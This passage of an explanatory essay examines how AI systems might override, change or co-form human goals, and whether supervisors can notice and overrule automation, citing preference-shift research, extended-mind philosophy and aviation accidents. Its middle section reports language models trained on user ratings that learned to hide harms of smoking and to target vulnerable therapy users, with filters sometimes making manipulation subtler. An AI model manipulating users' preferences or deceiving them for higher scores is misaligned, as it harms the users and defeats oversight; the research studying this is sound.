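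Kulveit and colleagues also describe politicians who still make the decisions on paper but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Even with plenty of time, these politicians might need more AI to review the advice seriously. Wiener similarly supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have directed the actions of a less intelligent Roman master, who had all the legal power. Delegating to another person can therefore also turn authority into a formality if the person in charge cannot judge the advice.

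Someone who sets a household thermostat meets all these conditions. They check almost nothing, but they notice if the room is cold and can change the setting or light a fire. An operator who meets none of the conditions may still be officially responsible for the outcome. Margondai and colleagues argue that responsibility should return to such an operator only once they have shown they can take over again, and that until then the developers and the organisations that deploy the system should share it.

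## The view that a helpful machine changes what people want

A person who can overrule a machine will do so only if they dislike what it is doing. A machine built to satisfy people might change what they like, and then nobody would have a reason to intervene. This could happen even if the machine had no aims of its own. If developers score a machine by how satisfied people are, the score rises both when the machine serves people's goals better and when their goals change to ones that are easier to serve.

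### A loop from machine to intention

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that most work on AI safety treats human intention as a starting point, which affects the machine but is not affected by it. But intentions have biological and social causes, and a machine that acts in a person's world becomes another cause. The person's intention shapes what the machine does, which then shapes the person's next intention.

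*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people's wants have causes. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. The paper also describes abstract values, such as security and benevolence, as fairly persistent. A machine can therefore probably change someone's immediate wants more easily than their values.

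Mitelut and colleagues add that people's sense of agency does little to protect their goals from outside influence. It helps them notice when somebody else moves their arm, but a goal that somebody else has planted still feels like their own.

### Agency as the goals that stay open

Their remedy is to score a machine separately on whether it preserves agency, which they define by the goals that will be open to a person in the future. Each goal *g* that would promote the person's well-being has a value *f*(*g*), which depends on how good it would be for them in the long run and whether they could achieve it. The person's agency is the sum of these values:

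*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*gₖ*)

To evaluate an action, the machine estimates what each goal would be worth afterwards and adds up these values. A large gain on one goal could hide the loss of another, so the calculation multiplies the new value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty weight. The machine then adds the approval it expects from the person to this score and chooses the action with the highest total.

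As written, the penalty fails in the worst case, when a goal is destroyed completely. If two goals are worth 5 each and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other, the weight multiplies the destroyed goal's value, which is zero. The total score therefore rises from 10 to 12, however severe the weight is. Applying the weight to the amount lost would fix this.

It is harder to settle who should judge the goals. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems must increasingly judge them, because people won't be able to foresee the effects of very complex actions. But if a machine decides which goals are good for a person and protects only those, the person has already lost some authority over their goals.

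### Four equal options and a small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated the loop. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four options with the same average payoff: 1 every time, 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, or 100 a hundredth of the time. A machine observed the results and estimated each option's value by temporal-difference learning, moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. A single win of 100 therefore lifts an estimate of 1 to about 11, and it takes a string of failures to bring it down. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the machine rated the four options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although all four were equally good on average.

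In the next version, the value that the person placed on each option drifted at random, and the person still chose all four about equally often. When the machine recommended the option it rated best and slightly raised that option's value to the person, the person ended up choosing a single option nearly all the time, even though each nudge was only 1/200 of the size of the random influence. The person also collected more reward than without the machine, so this would have scored as a success on a measure of satisfaction.

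Drift and nudges add up differently, which makes the result less surprising. If each random change moves a value one unit up or down, most of the changes cancel, and after 10,000 of them the value is typically about 100 units from where it started. Ten thousand nudges of 1/200 of a unit in the same direction add up to 50 units, half the typical drift. The nudges also tend to keep favouring the same option, because raising its value makes the machine more likely to recommend it again.

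The narrowing was weaker but still happened when the machine worked only from the person's original values. A hard limit on how far the machine could move any value preserved more of the choices, a result the researchers call trivial.

The researchers assumed much of what a sceptic would want them to show. They programmed the recommendations to raise an option's value, so the simulation isn't evidence that real recommendations do this. The simulated person never gets bored, has no other advisers and cannot stop using the machine. The machine doesn't plan, and it narrows the person's choices only as a side effect of recommending whatever looks best. Mitelut and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI systems will converge on changing human intentions because this makes their task easier. That can happen only if the machine's objective rewards the change.

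### A reward function that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out which objectives lead a machine to change what people want. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a set of situations and actions, probabilities for how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that gives every step a number. The machine has to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the model treats it as fixed.

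Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states for the person, each with its own reward function. The machine's actions can move the person from one state to another and so change the person's goals. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

The same step can now have several values, because the person may judge it differently in each state. Sometimes one policy is best by every reward function. Otherwise, we have to choose which of the person's judgements counts before we can call any policy best.

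### Five against ten

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write short stories. Each day it can help with her writing, leave her alone, or work on turning her into a fan of stories it generates. At present, a day of help is worth 5 to her, a day alone 0, and a day of generated stories −10. If the assistant makes her a fan, the change takes effect overnight and lasts. From then on, a day of generated stories is worth 10 to her, a day alone 0, and a day of help −10. Without the assistant, she would keep wanting to write.

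Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they use. In this example, they lead to the following choices:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Shifts her, given at least five days | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Shifts her | Ignores all her earlier judgements |
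| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Helps her write | Locks in old goals and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have developed without the assistant | Helps her write | Gives up on improving her goals and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided her goals develop as they would have without the assistant | Helps her write | Forbids any teaching that changes goals |
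| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Helps her write | Weakens the system and still allows quick influence |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of her, which the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Makes the designers decide which goals are right |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of her the assistant could bring about | Nothing | Often forbids all help |

Under real-time reward, the shift scores -10 on the first day and 10 on every later day. Its total equals that of a steady 5 a day on the fourth day and exceeds it from the fifth. Carroll and colleagues argue that this objective most closely matches recommender systems trained on clicks by reinforcement learning, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading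 it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Both comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions.

Initial reward would hold the woman to her original goal even if she later changed her mind for good reasons, so it is less safe than it looks. It can also reward an assistant for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every step of his new life at −10.

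Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. A policy passes only if every version of the person that the machine could produce would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. In the example, this rules out even the help the woman asked for, because she would hate that help if the assistant had already shifted her, although that shift may never happen.

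Knowing all of the woman's preferences would not settle whose judgement should count. If she had begun as a fan of generated stories and the assistant had turned her into a writer, the numbers would be the same, but many more people would approve. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples that have identical numbers. In one, an AI system shows Bob conspiracy theories until he wants more of them. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired Diana off the couch until she is glad of the nudges. Most people would probably favour the judgement of the earlier Bob and the later Diana, but nothing in the numbers supports treating the two cases differently.

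### Whether real systems have the incentive

A machine will learn to raise its score by changing people's goals only if it can influence those goals, its objective covers a long enough period to include the benefit, and its training finds this strategy.

Systems that talk to people or choose what they see can influence some of the things people want, but only experiments on people can show how much this influence affects their lasting goals.

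How long a period the objective covers matters because influencing a person often lowers reward at first. Carroll and colleagues study a simplified setting with two reward functions and a one-way change from one to the other. They prove that causing the change yields more real-time reward over any long enough period if the person's average reward afterwards can exceed the best average possible without it.

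Developers could avoid influencing what users want by scoring a system only on immediate results, but that removes only slow influence. Clickbait gets clicks right away but loses the user's trust later, so a system scored this way would always choose it. YouTube explored scoring over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Recent methods for personalising language models mostly take the user's goals as given. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for targeting the preferences they currently infer, which leaves out changes in the user. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that learns from users' follow-up messages without changing the model itself. It assumes that users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a more satisfying answer. The paper acknowledges that a user's goals may change, but it uses the same satisfaction function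 for answers before and after the feedback. If the user has come to like the kind of answer the model gives, this could look the same as the model having learned what the user likes.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training that continues while people use the model. One test introduced a new preference every 500 interactions, for 1,500 interactions in total, and a small model learned each preference while keeping the earlier ones. In another test the preference changed, and the model reversed what it had learned. The researchers defined these preferences themselves, so they showed that a model can adapt when preferences change but did not test whether it would change what people want.

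If a company used such a method on its customers, it would train each version of the model on people whom earlier versions had already influenced. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not correct such a change, because a person who has changed may ask for more of the same.

The best evidence that training can produce a manipulative strategy comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

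In the setting closest to a change of goals, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and users went ahead much more often.

In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users were open to manipulation. It learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

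These experiments show that ordinary training can find such strategies without anyone intending it, but they are only partly about changing goals. The therapist's vulnerable users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model learned to indulge a desire rather than create one. Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with the undecided users is unrealistic.

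Systems in use can therefore plausibly influence at least some of what people want, and the objective of a recommender system trained over long periods can cover that change. None of these studies shows a deployed system that learned to change people's goals because doing so raised its score.

People's goals could also change without any such incentive, as they did in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests how this might happen during long-term use of a chatbot. As the history grows, the chatbot's replies depend more on its own earlier guesses about the user and less on the latest message. Yao imagines an exhausted user who repeatedly refuses to write a report due the next morning. The chatbot treats each refusal as a sign that it needs a better strategy. The user finally gives in, finishes the report in half an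 hour with the chatbot's help and feels a little proud. Yao offers no experiment, so the scene illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

### Teaching, advice and manipulation

A good friend might have pushed the user to write the report too. Teachers, therapists and coaches change what people want, often deliberately, and their pupils and clients are often grateful. Kanwal and Tran call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable", and criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be a system's main purpose, as with a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

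This is a good reply to anyone who wants machines to leave people's goals exactly as they are, but it doesn't answer the worry that an objective may favour whichever changes raise the score. A music teacher often makes pupils harder to please, because those who learn to hear wrong notes may enjoy their own playing less for a while. An assistant that developers score on satisfaction has little incentive to do that. In the example, it shifts the woman towards generated stories only because 10 is more than 5. Researchers could check whether the changes a system causes mostly lead towards goals it serves well. Advertisers have a similar incentive, which may be why people tend to trust them less than teachers.

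Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should promote a person's well-being only within five limits:

- It should not create lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the result when they look back on it.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with a baseline.
- Factual errors that affect their preferences should not grow.
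- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the woman in the example endorses the shift after it happens. The limit on factual errors would count against the model that hid the consequences of smoking, but the woman could come to prefer generated stories without believing anything false.

The limit on how far and how fast preferences move is the most promising for her case, but it depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. If an assistant turned her into a fan of its own stories, the shift would stand out compared with the effect of a human writing coach, but it could look small compared with the effect of the video feed she might otherwise have spent her evenings on. They leave the baseline and the thresholds open, and they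 add that using no intervention as the baseline doesn't work for cases such as addiction, where a person's existing preferences harm them.

Carroll and colleagues also mention letting people express preferences about how their preferences change. Diana could tell her trainer in the morning to push her in the evening, and the woman could tell her assistant to criticise her stories but never to offer its own. This would give people some say in advance over later changes. But people can't always foresee what they will come to value, and a machine that talks to them every day may also influence which changes they agree to.

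## The view that goals belong to the person and machine together

On the fourth view, a person may not have a finished goal before the machine contributes. The three views so far assume that the person starts with one, which the machine then serves, overrides or changes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a diner who is having fish on a hot day. He begins to suggest a fresh white wine but can't think of one. His smart glasses, which have filmed the wine list and have a record of his tastes, whisper a name, and he orders it. Until then he wanted a fresh white wine but no particular bottle, so nobody can check his order against an earlier choice of bottle.

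On this view, a goal that comes out of an exchange between a person and a machine belongs to both. If many goals form like this, it may be a mistake to ask whether a goal is the person's or the machine's.

### A notebook as part of the mind

The best-known argument that a person extends beyond the body is about thinking and memory. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head still counts when part of it happens outside. They cite research on Tetris, a game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so Clark and Chalmers count pressing it as part of the players' thinking.

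The argument then moves to beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the address before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make this a clear case:

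- Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure whether a person must have endorsed something in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may also pick up beliefs without noticing. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that outside processes can be part of a person's thinking from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. The second claim matters more here because a goal, like a belief, is a particular mental state.

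### From beliefs to goals

A notebook can store goals as well. If Otto writes down that he wants to see an exhibition, forgets, and goes the next day because he reads the entry, the entry has played much the same role as a lasting wish does in Inga. Clark and Chalmers briefly suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold an "extended desire" of the customer's.

But goals lack a safeguard that beliefs have. If the notebook gives the wrong street for the museum, Otto will find no museum there and can correct the entry. He has no such check on an entry about what he wants. Suppose a neighbour secretly writes in the notebook that Otto wants to give the neighbour his savings. Otto has the notebook with him, finds the entry easily and trusts it at once, so the entry lacks only his past endorsement.

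Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes what someone else has written in his notebook. If a neighbour tampered with the notebook and added a goal, most people would say that the goal was the neighbour's and that Otto had been wronged. A stored goal is therefore Otto's because he endorsed it in the past, though past endorsement is the feature Clark and Chalmers were least sure about.

Clark and Chalmers also conclude that the self extends beyond the body, so interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. This gives Otto a stronger complaint against his neighbour. Their view can therefore support a demand for more protection from outside influence, even though it makes the boundary of the person less obvious.

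### A notebook that writes its own entries

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that the usual conditions for counting a resource as part of someone's mind assume that the resource is passive and generates nothing itself. Otto's notebook, for example, contains only what he wrote in it. With a passive tool, it is reasonable to think that the less users notice it, the more directly it responds to them. A smart tennis racket that anticipates and adjusts a player's movements may also feel effortless to use, even though it determines part of the stroke.

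They develop the idea of "midtention", a term from an earlier article by Barandiaran and Almendros for something between intending a result and using an outside resource to get it. Midtention occurs when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of authorship. People in a conversation exchange whole sentences or finished pieces of work, but in midtention the contributions alternate more finely, as when software completes a phrase while someone is still writing it. A brain implant could in principle make the alternation finer still.

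Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare the machine's output to road signs, which serve a purpose without understanding it, except that the machine can produce new signs. They don't credit the machine with purposes of its own, so their account supports joint production of a result more than joint ownership of a goal.

It also doesn't settle who decided. They accept that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but also out of laziness or a fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. All of these cases can count as midtention as long as the person feels like the author, and a person can still feel that way after losing the power to change the outcome.

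*Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) takes a more relaxed view, calling it "our basic nature" to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. This is plausible, but we can infer little from people's long experience with notebooks about how they will cope with a tool that suggests their next thought.

### Preferences formed in the interaction

Psychology offers more direct support for the idea that goals are often unfinished. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct their preferences by interacting with the world. They cite the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people form provisional aims while acting and adjust them based on the results. They also cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. The preferences people express may also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them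 or price them.

Making a choice most often changes a person's preferences when those preferences were weak or uncertain. The diner's preference among white wines fits that description, but his wish to avoid food poisoning doesn't. The evidence therefore supports the fourth view better for details and new pursuits than for a person's most settled goals.

Kanwal and Tran express the idea as a model of how a person and their surroundings change together:

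(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*( · | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences and *b* their beliefs. The next values of all three depend on the current ones, on the AI system's action *a*, and on the interaction's design *m*, which includes how options are framed. The AI system helps to cause the person's next preferences, but *θ* still describes the person alone. Evidence that goals form jointly doesn't show that they belong to both parties, just as parents' influence on a child's taste in music doesn't make that taste partly theirs.

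The model also keeps *a* separate from *m* because designers and institutions decide how the interaction is set up. A company may therefore have done much to shape a goal that seems to come from a person and a machine.

### Agency as a relationship

Research on brain implants offers a different argument for shared goals. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* (2021) draws on disability theory to compare help from these devices with help from caregivers and family, and concludes that users and devices take part in "a kind of co-agency". *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a commentary on Brown's work, reports his more cautious view that stimulators are more than props but less than full fellow agents, and that users must sometimes negotiate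 with them.

Relational accounts of identity also reject the idea of a finished inner self. *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* describes Mackenzie and Walker's view that people create their self-conception by developing stories about themselves, and that there is no real self to discover.

*A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* describes philosophers who go much further. Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that agency is always a product of people and technology together. Bruno Latour defines an agent as anything that makes a difference to the state of affairs, so a speed bump is an agent because drivers slow down for it. Under this definition, it is easy to show that a machine has agency, but we can no longer tell from that whose goals decide the outcome.

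The comparison with caregivers is more useful, because people already know that care can go wrong. A caregiver who helps a man put on the shirt he picked supports his agency, while one who picks the shirt for him because it is quicker takes some of it away, even though both have a relationship with him. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* recommends that users develop skills for reflecting on a device's influence and consider what loved ones notice about it, which makes sense only if some influences are less welcome than others.

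Some users also worry about alienation or a perceived lack of control. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes Schönau and colleagues, who find many examples of these concerns in the literature.

### A goal that neither party had

In the debate over cyborgism, one commenter suspected that a coupled system might develop a goal that neither part had held. This could happen through a simple feedback loop. Suppose a writer always picks the most vivid of several continuations from a language model, and the model tends to match the style of the text so far. Each vivid passage makes the next continuations more vivid, until the story is lurid. The writer never wanted a lurid story, and the model needn't have had any preference about it.

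If someone then inserted a calm chapter and the story became lurid again within a few pages, the pair would be correcting a disturbance, as a goal-directed system does. An observer might reasonably say that the pair has a goal of keeping the story lurid.

Chin and colleagues, however, define a goal as a state that someone desires, and nobody desires this one. The pair instead has a stable tendency that prevents the writer from getting what they wanted. So even if coupled systems develop goals of their own, the person may experience this as an ordinary loss of control.

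### If the pair wanted it, nothing went wrong

The fourth view has a serious problem if it counts every outcome as the joint system's goal, because then nobody could ever lose control. In the Pittsburgh study, lifting the wrong cube would not have been an error, because lifting that cube would have been the joint goal of the man and the software. Similarly, someone radicalised by a video feed would have lost nothing, because the person and the feed would have reached the new goal together.

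A related dispute concerns brain stimulation. *Becoming more oneself?* welcomes the attention that Françoise Baylis's relational account of identity pays to society's influence. But it objects that the account gives too little basis for questioning the story a person tells about themselves, even when stimulation threatens their ability to make informed and rational choices.

It makes the same objection to Marya Schechtman's narrative account, although that account sets some limits. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* explains that Schechtman requires people to be able to say why they have adopted their story, and requires the story to fit the facts about human beings and their surroundings. These limits would exclude some delusions but little of the kind of influence the diner receives, because he can truthfully explain that he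 wanted something fresh to go with the fish.

Another way to identify a loss is to ask whether the original person still exists. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this question in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. Many people who hope to merge with AI believe that a person is a pattern of computation, which could continue in a machine. Schneider borrows a case from a novel in which a dying man has his brain scanned and copied into an android, then climbs out of the scanner, still dying. The android has the same pattern, but they can't both be him. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person, and that the real man is the one who follows a continuous path through space and time. She also warns that radical enhancement could end a person's existence without any copying, if it changed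 too much.

If she is right, the person who agreed to the merger would be gone, so the merged being might achieve everything it wanted without fulfilling any of that person's goals. But her argument concerns uploading and radical enhancement, and the diner with his glasses is plainly the same man as before. *Clarifying the Normative Significance* distinguishes whether someone is still the same individual from who they take themselves to be, and finds that brain stimulation more plausibly threatens their sense of who they are. A useful test therefore has to work for people who remain the same individuals after the coupling.

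In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Facal proposes that people can remain themselves while using AI-assisted brain-computer interfaces if a stable structure of endorsing beliefs, reasons and intentions persists, even without an unbroken chain of causes in the brain. This makes identity a question of endorsement, which philosophers of autonomy have studied for decades.

### Endorsement and history

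In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. On this account, a goal is a person's own if, on reflection, they want it to move them to act.

In 1991, John Christman added the question of whether the person would have resisted the desire's development if they had paid attention to how it was happening. He also required that nothing had impaired their ability to reflect on it.

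Neither test requires a goal to have been fully formed before the coupling, so both are compatible with the fourth view's most persuasive claim, that a goal can form entirely in an exchange with a machine and still be the person's own.

In the diner's case, the wine's seller had paid to have the glasses promote it, and two other wines on the list might have suited him just as well. The order easily passes Frankfurt's test, because the diner is happy to act on a desire for cold white wine with fish. Under Christman's test, the desire for that bottle isn't fully his own if he would have resisted the suggestion had he known about the payment. If he wouldn't have minded, the desire passes.

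So the history test can detect a problem that the endorsement test misses. It can also give different results for two diners who order the same wine, which seems right, because people may reasonably differ over how much advertising they will accept. In either case, the diner's higher-level goal of a pleasant meal may be unchanged.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how people react to learning such a history. In the study, 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot for a month, and the researchers then revealed the goal it had been given for each conversation. Some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted, as if someone had secretly been in control. The researchers describe control over the conversations as "co-constructed turn-by-turn", yet they had chosen the chatbot's goals themselves and hadn't initially told the participants.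 The study concerns perceived control in conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's lasting goals would have failed Christman's test.

### When the machine also shapes the reflection

Suppose the diner has worn the glasses for ten years. Besides recommending wines, they have answered his questions about what sort of person he is, and he has come to see himself as someone who hates deliberating and likes to be guided. He wants the wine and wants to be moved by suggestions like this one. His order now passes Frankfurt's test more easily, because the glasses have influenced both his desire and his judgement of it. Asking whether he also endorses his wish to be guided won't help if the glasses have influenced that answer too.

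Frankfurt could accept this result because he held that it doesn't matter what caused a person's endorsement, but many people would not. The test is also inconclusive when a device directly changes a person's reflection, as with a patient whose wishes differed depending on whether his brain stimulator was on.

Christman's test does take causes into account, but the diner may pass it as well. Years of using the glasses may have led him to think that paid suggestions are a fair exchange for a useful service, so when he learns exactly how he came to want the wine, he doesn't object. Christman requires unimpaired reflection to exclude cases like this, but the diner is sober, well informed and able to give reasons for his view. To call his reflection impaired, we need a standard for healthy reflection. That standard can't simply be freedom from influence, because his parents and friends have influenced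 how he thinks too.

One standard is what he would have said before he bought the glasses. That would let his earlier views override everything he has learned since. Carroll and colleagues found the same fault in judging an assistant by a person's initial goals. Another standard is what he would say after a few months without the glasses, once he had talked it over with people who don't wear them. This seems fairer, though he may still think in ways he picked up while wearing them.

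He may also lack the facts he needs to judge. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that a system can be closely fitted to both its user and the aims of the company that built it. The diner may never learn that anyone paid for the suggestion unless the system is open to inspection and trustworthy auditors have examined it.

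## Whether a supervisor can still notice and overrule the machine

The four views disagree first about supervision. People can keep setting the goals for machines that act by themselves only if they can notice when a machine is pursuing the wrong target and stop it. If they usually can't, their authority is already a formality. Aviation offers some of the best evidence, because autopilots have flown airliners for decades and investigators can often reconstruct a failed flight second by second.

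A supervisor has to perceive what the machine is doing, know what target it is pursuing, and be able to change its course. Losing any one of these can cause an accident.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

An autopilot has different modes for different kinds of target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent, and the same knob may do different things in different modes. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, like typing a password with caps lock on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a breakdown of the person and machine together, because the user has lost track of the mode and the machine gives the same input two meanings.

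*How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) argued that automation had made the old problem of mode errors worse. More modes give pilots more ways to do a task, but also require them to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in. An autopilot can also change modes by itself, such as when the plane reaches a chosen altitude, and then fly for a long time without further input. A pilot may not see the effect of a mode error for several minutes, whereas a typist sees the wrong letters at once.

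Several studies have examined pilots in highly automated cockpits. A NASA report by Sarter and Woods (1993) includes two of these, both about the flight management system, a computer that helps pilots plan and fly a route. In the first, they collected pilots' experiences of the system in everyday flying. In the second, they gave 20 airline pilots tasks in a simulator to test what the pilots knew about the system and whether they could tell what it was doing. The pilots handled routine tasks well but had difficulty mostly in unusual situations under time pressure, when a supervisor is most needed.

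In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings wrote about automation surprises, in which a machine acts, or fails to act, in a way its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Pilots describing such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Sarter and Woods also published a survey that year in which 167 Airbus A320 pilots described their experiences with the plane's automation.

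These studies show that trained professionals can lose track of what a machine is doing, but they do not show how often this leads to harm. A surprise can even be useful, because it means the pilot has noticed something. A mode error is more dangerous if nobody notices it until it is too late.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the last minute of the flight, when the plane started its final descent in the right place but came down at 3,300 feet a minute instead of the required rate of about 800.

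A320 pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a rate in feet per minute. The same knob set the value in both modes, and the same small window displayed it. Before the approach, the captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would appear as "-3.3" in angle mode. In rate mode, the window left off the last two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33". Each click of the knob changed the angle by 0.1 degrees or the rate by 100 feet a minute, so 33 clicks from zero would set either descent.

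The rate that goes with an angle depends on the plane's speed:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At 140 knots, an aircraft descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees loses about 820 feet a minute. Entering the same digits in the other mode makes it descend four times as fast.

Investigators never established for certain that this happened. *Direct causes of the accident* (1993), a chapter of the Commission of Investigation's report, calls it "quite probable" that the crew either mixed up the modes or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the control panel malfunctioned. The commission's *Facts established by the investigation* (1993) states that the autopilot was almost certainly in rate mode. If the crew did mix up the modes, the captain wanted the right descent and dialled the right digits, but gave the autopilot the wrong target.

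The crew had about a minute to notice. The vertical speed display should have turned amber some 40 seconds before the impact. With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes, apparently because the plane was gaining speed, but he didn't look for the cause. Twelve seconds later he said they would have to watch that the plane didn't descend. Both pilots were busy lining the plane up with the runway, and neither tried to take over from the autopilot, which was still flying a second before the plane hit the mountain.

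So the pilots could still act until the end, but before then they had most likely lost track of the machine's target. The main flight display showed the heading, speed and altitude they had selected, but not the selected descent. In the panel window, the digits were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. The main display put a box around any new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to be looking almost directly at the mode to read it.

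The pilots then failed to notice the descent itself, although the instruments showed it. The Commission of Investigation explains this partly through trust. Pilots need some trust in a plane's systems, or they would be overwhelmed by checking everything, but with too much trust they check too rarely. The captain had put off moving to the A320 for as long as he could and seems to have doubted his ability to fly it, yet he probably trusted the basic autopilot modes, which resembled those on older planes he knew. A supervisor can therefore be wary of a machine in general and still fail to check the part that matters.

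The cockpit layout was only one of the causes. The pilots hardly spoke to each other and skipped many of the checks they were supposed to call aloud. They had also changed their approach late, which left them with a lot to do at once. The commission could not show that the controls and displays alone would have caused the error.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots noticed that something was wrong and tried to counteract the machine. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The plane had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, which it measured with a single sensor. On both flights, that sensor gave a false reading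 and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air captain used switches on his control column to counter the movement more than 20 times. Each time, the software could start again after five seconds. The captain could tell what the plane was doing and could counter it temporarily, but he didn't know what the software, MCAS, was designed to do because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

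The crew could also have stopped it for good with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the stabiliser. Different pilots had used these switches the day before, when the same plane had the same fault, and had landed safely. Both crews were able to overrule the machine, but only the earlier one worked out that the switches would do it.

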